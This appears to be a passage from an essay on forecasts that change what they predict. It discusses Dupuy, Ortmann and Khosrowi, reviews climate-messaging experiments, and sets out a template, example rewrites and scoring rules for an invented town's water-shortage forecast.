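*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) explains that Dupuy requires a theory of time to be consistent and useful, but not necessarily true. His method depends on people believing that the future is fixed, and they may stop believing it once they learn why he proposed it. Those who believe the disaster is certain may give up, like the patient in the Idle Argument. The method also needs wide agreement, and companies that profit from fossil fuels have little reason to agree. Dupuy himself says enlightened doomsaying is "not a blueprint for political action".

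Even Noah's carpenter doesn't treat the future as fixed, since he offers to help make the prophecy false. An ark saves its passengers but doesn't stop the flood, so Noah could truthfully have said that a flood was coming and that anyone without a boat would drown.

### What forecasters owe the public

Ortmann identifies four possible wrongs when scientists use predictions to steer people without saying so:

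- They present an attempt to change behaviour as a neutral prediction.
- They take on a job that belongs to politicians or other people with a mandate to do it.
- They describe the danger inaccurately.
- They pursue an outcome that some of the people affected don't want.

None of these applies to a doctor who tells a patient, "If you exercise, you will live longer." The doctor is trying to change the patient's behaviour, but does so openly and leaves the patient better informed.

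Ortmann thinks even hidden steering can sometimes be justified, and gives an example from climate policy. Many experts describe climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which each country gains by continuing to pollute whatever the others do. Kopec suggested in 2017 that this model might be partly self-fulfilling, because governments that accept it conclude that cooperation is hopeless. If he is right, scientists influence governments whether they promote the model or drop it. That seems correct, but it doesn't justify hiding anything. Scientists could publish the model and add that it may become true because governments believe it.

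Dishonesty also erodes the public's trust in forecasters, which is easy to lose even when they are honest. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists an erosion of trust among the possible consequences of predictions that change what they predict. If epidemics keep turning out smaller than forecast because people stayed at home, the public may decide that the scientists are too pessimistic. Honest scientists can answer by pointing to the conditions they published, but those who exaggerated have no good answer.

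*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that predictions that shape outcomes create new responsibilities for the people who develop and use predictive systems, and for regulators and policymakers. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen) sets out two duties for people who develop or use software that predicts whether a defendant will commit more crimes. They must make sure the software predicts only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction, and they are accountable for any harm that results if it does otherwise. For example, a high score might lead to a longer sentence, which could make it harder for the defendant to find honest work afterwards. If that led the defendant to commit another crime, the prediction would have helped cause it.

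A warning can't meet the first duty in the same way, because its purpose is to change behaviour. The nearest equivalent is a clearly labelled baseline forecast that leaves out the warning's effect. The second duty applies directly to warnings. An economist who has good reason to fear a bank run should consider whether a public announcement would start one, and whether telling the central bank privately would do more good. It is best to decide this before publishing because, as King and Mertens point out, self-fulfilling predictions make it hard to hold anyone accountable afterwards.

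Khosrowi also proposes a rule called *orthogonality*, which says that modellers should make the same choices whichever outcome they consider desirable. An engineer breaks this rule if she would publish 60% if she wanted the dam drained and 30% if she didn't. Ortmann objects that the rule asks scientists to ignore harm they can foresee, and that ignoring it is itself a value judgement. This is a good objection to using the rule to decide whether, when or to whom to announce a number, but a much weaker objection to using it when calculating the number.

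### Does gloomy wording make people act?

The largest experiment on this question, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. It then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Finally, people could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

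Material meant to arouse negative emotions increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than anything else in the experiment. But people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group, and support for climate policies fell among those who doubted climate change or were unsure about it. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support by 2.6%, more than any other approach, though it also seemed to reduce tree planting. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting.

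Impatience, more than gloom, may explain why people planted fewer trees, since the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest. After the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the other approaches seemed to increase planting. The safest conclusion is that a message can make people more willing to share it without making them more willing to do any work. A forecaster who judges a warning by how often people share it may therefore choose the wrong wording.

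In a newer American experiment, imagining a bad future did make people more willing to act. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, assigned 7,624 adults to one of 17 exercises or to none, then asked about their plans for 12 actions, such as eating vegan meals, volunteering and donating. The exercise that increased intentions the most had people imagine themselves in a bad future that could result from failing to address climate change. It also made them angrier and more afraid. Imagining a good future that could result from climate action did not clearly increase intentions.

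Learning how much various actions would reduce emissions convinced people that the actions mattered but did not make them intend to do more, whereas making a detailed plan for one action did. This suggests a warning should give people something specific to do, as well as evidence that it works. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments with more than 27,000 people and similarly found that frightening messages usually worked, and worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger.

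Sinclair and colleagues measured only intentions, and it is easier to get people to intend to act than to get them to do an hour of dull work. Neither climate experiment compared a prediction of certain disaster with a conditional warning, so neither tests Dupuy's idea directly. But in the most effective American exercise, people imagined a future that they could still prevent. A forecaster can therefore frighten people into wanting to act without telling them that the disaster is certain.

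Readers also have to remember the condition. The *New York Times* headline about 1.4 million Ebola cases left it out, so people who read only the headline never saw it. A forecaster can test a draft by showing it to a dozen people and asking them the next day what it predicted. If most of them remember the number but not the condition, the draft needs rewriting.

### A template

Suppose that Larkford, an invented town, may run short of water in the summer of 2027. Its council will vote by March 1 on a package of two measures: repairing leaking pipes and banning garden watering. On January 15, the water company's forecasters publish this:

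| Item | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Event and date | Between June 1 and September 30, 2027, the company cuts off water to at least 10,000 homes for seven days in a row |
| Risk with no further response | 40%, if the rules in force on January 15 stay as they are |
| Risk under a named response | 10%, if the council approves both measures by March 1 and carries them out |
| Chance of that response | 60% |
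| Overall risk | 22% |
| Does this allow for publication? | Yes. If the company published nothing, the chance of the response would be 30% and the overall risk 31% |
| What would show that the baseline was wrong? | Meter readings in February show that leaks waste less than 15% of the town's water. The baseline assumes 30% |

The overall figure comes from the usual formula:

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

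This calculation assumes that the council's vote isn't a sign of how dry the summer will be. That assumption is reasonable for a vote in February but not for one in July, when the council might act because the reservoir was already low.

The second row is worded "no *further* response" because the town has probably done something already, perhaps asking people to take shorter showers. Without a date, readers can't tell whether the 40% includes the effect of that request. The row on publication shows that the forecasters expect their own warning to reduce the risk by nine percentage points, a claim others can dispute.

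In the last row, a full reservoir in April would reduce the danger, but it might only mean that the winter was wet, which a good forecaster could not have known in January. The February meter readings test an assumption behind the 40%, and they arrive before the repairs can affect them.

Most people won't read a table, so the forecasters also need a headline that is hard to quote without its condition. "Fixing leaks and banning garden watering would cut Larkford's risk of losing water from 40% to 10%" is long, but a newspaper can't easily shorten it to "Larkford will lose its water". Below the headline, the forecasters could describe a week of queuing at water tankers with buckets, as long as they explain that this has a 40% chance of happening without those measures.

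### Three sentences rewritten

| Poor sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|
| Larkford will run out of water. | There is a 22% chance that 10,000 Larkford homes will lose their water for a week this summer, allowing for the chance that the council acts. |
| Larkford will run out of water unless we act. | If the council does nothing more, there is a 40% chance that 10,000 homes will lose their water for a week this summer. Repairing leaks and banning garden watering would reduce it to 10%. |
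| Experts have slashed their forecast from 22% to 10%. | The council has approved the repairs and the watering ban, so the risk has fallen from 22% to 10%. Without them it would still be 40%. |

The first poor sentence sounds more certain than the forecasters are, and it doesn't show whether they expect the council to act. If they meant the baseline, they should give the 40% and its condition instead.

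"Unless we act" is better because it at least mentions a response. But it doesn't specify who should do what, so a family might take shorter showers and think the problem solved. It also implies that disaster is certain if nobody acts. Many readers will infer that acting guarantees safety, although the phrase doesn't strictly imply that. Even if the town repairs its pipes, it has a 10% chance of losing its water, and if that happens, those readers will feel that the forecasters misled them.

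The third sentence has the right numbers but suggests that the experts made a mistake. People similarly said Neil Ferguson had been wrong when his forecast of COVID-19 deaths fell after Britain locked down. The better version explains why the forecast changed and repeats the unchanged baseline.

### When one number is enough

A forecast should give a single number when nothing its readers do could noticeably change the probability. Rain forecasts are an everyday example, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A firm that rents out water tankers also needs only the overall figure, a 22% chance of a busy summer in Larkford. The 40% is useful to the firm only for understanding how the forecasters reached the 22%.

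One number is also enough once the response has been decided. After the council has approved the package and hired the workers, 10% is the useful figure for planning, though the forecasters should keep the 40% on record for anyone who later asks whether the work was necessary.

In an emergency, the best message may contain no number. Ortmann cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that scientists can be justified in switching from conditional advice to "Do X now!" in extreme situations that require immediate action. If a dam is about to burst, people downstream need to know which road to take, and the engineers can publish their probabilities later.

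### Keeping a record

The forecasters should save a dated copy of the forecast that nobody can edit, so that it can be scored later. The forecast should define the event and the response precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether each occurred, and name the person or organisation that will decide. It also needs a rule for awkward cases. For example, the forecasters might agree in advance that if the council approves both measures but repairs only half the pipes, they will score the overall forecast but neither conditional one.

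When something changes, they should add a new entry and keep the old one. If they replace the 22% with 10% after the vote, nobody can check what they expected before it or how well they predicted the council's decision.

Suppose that the council carries out both measures and Larkford keeps its water. The quadratic score then gives these results:

| Forecast | What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
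| 60% chance of the response | The council acted | 0.16 |
| 10% risk with the response | No cut-off | 0.01 |
| 22% overall risk | No cut-off | 0.0484 |
| 40% risk with no further response | Nobody can observe this | No score |

One set of penalties means very little, since a forecaster who had given the risk a 0% chance would have scored even better. The forecasters should check their calibration over many forecasts, grouped by type, because someone who predicts droughts well can still be bad at predicting what councils will do.

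The forecasters can't score the 40% baseline, but they can still check it against the February meter readings. If the readings show that leaks waste 29% of the town's water, an important assumption behind the baseline was about right. If the figure is 12%, the forecasters should admit that the baseline was too high, even though the town followed their advice and nobody lost their water.
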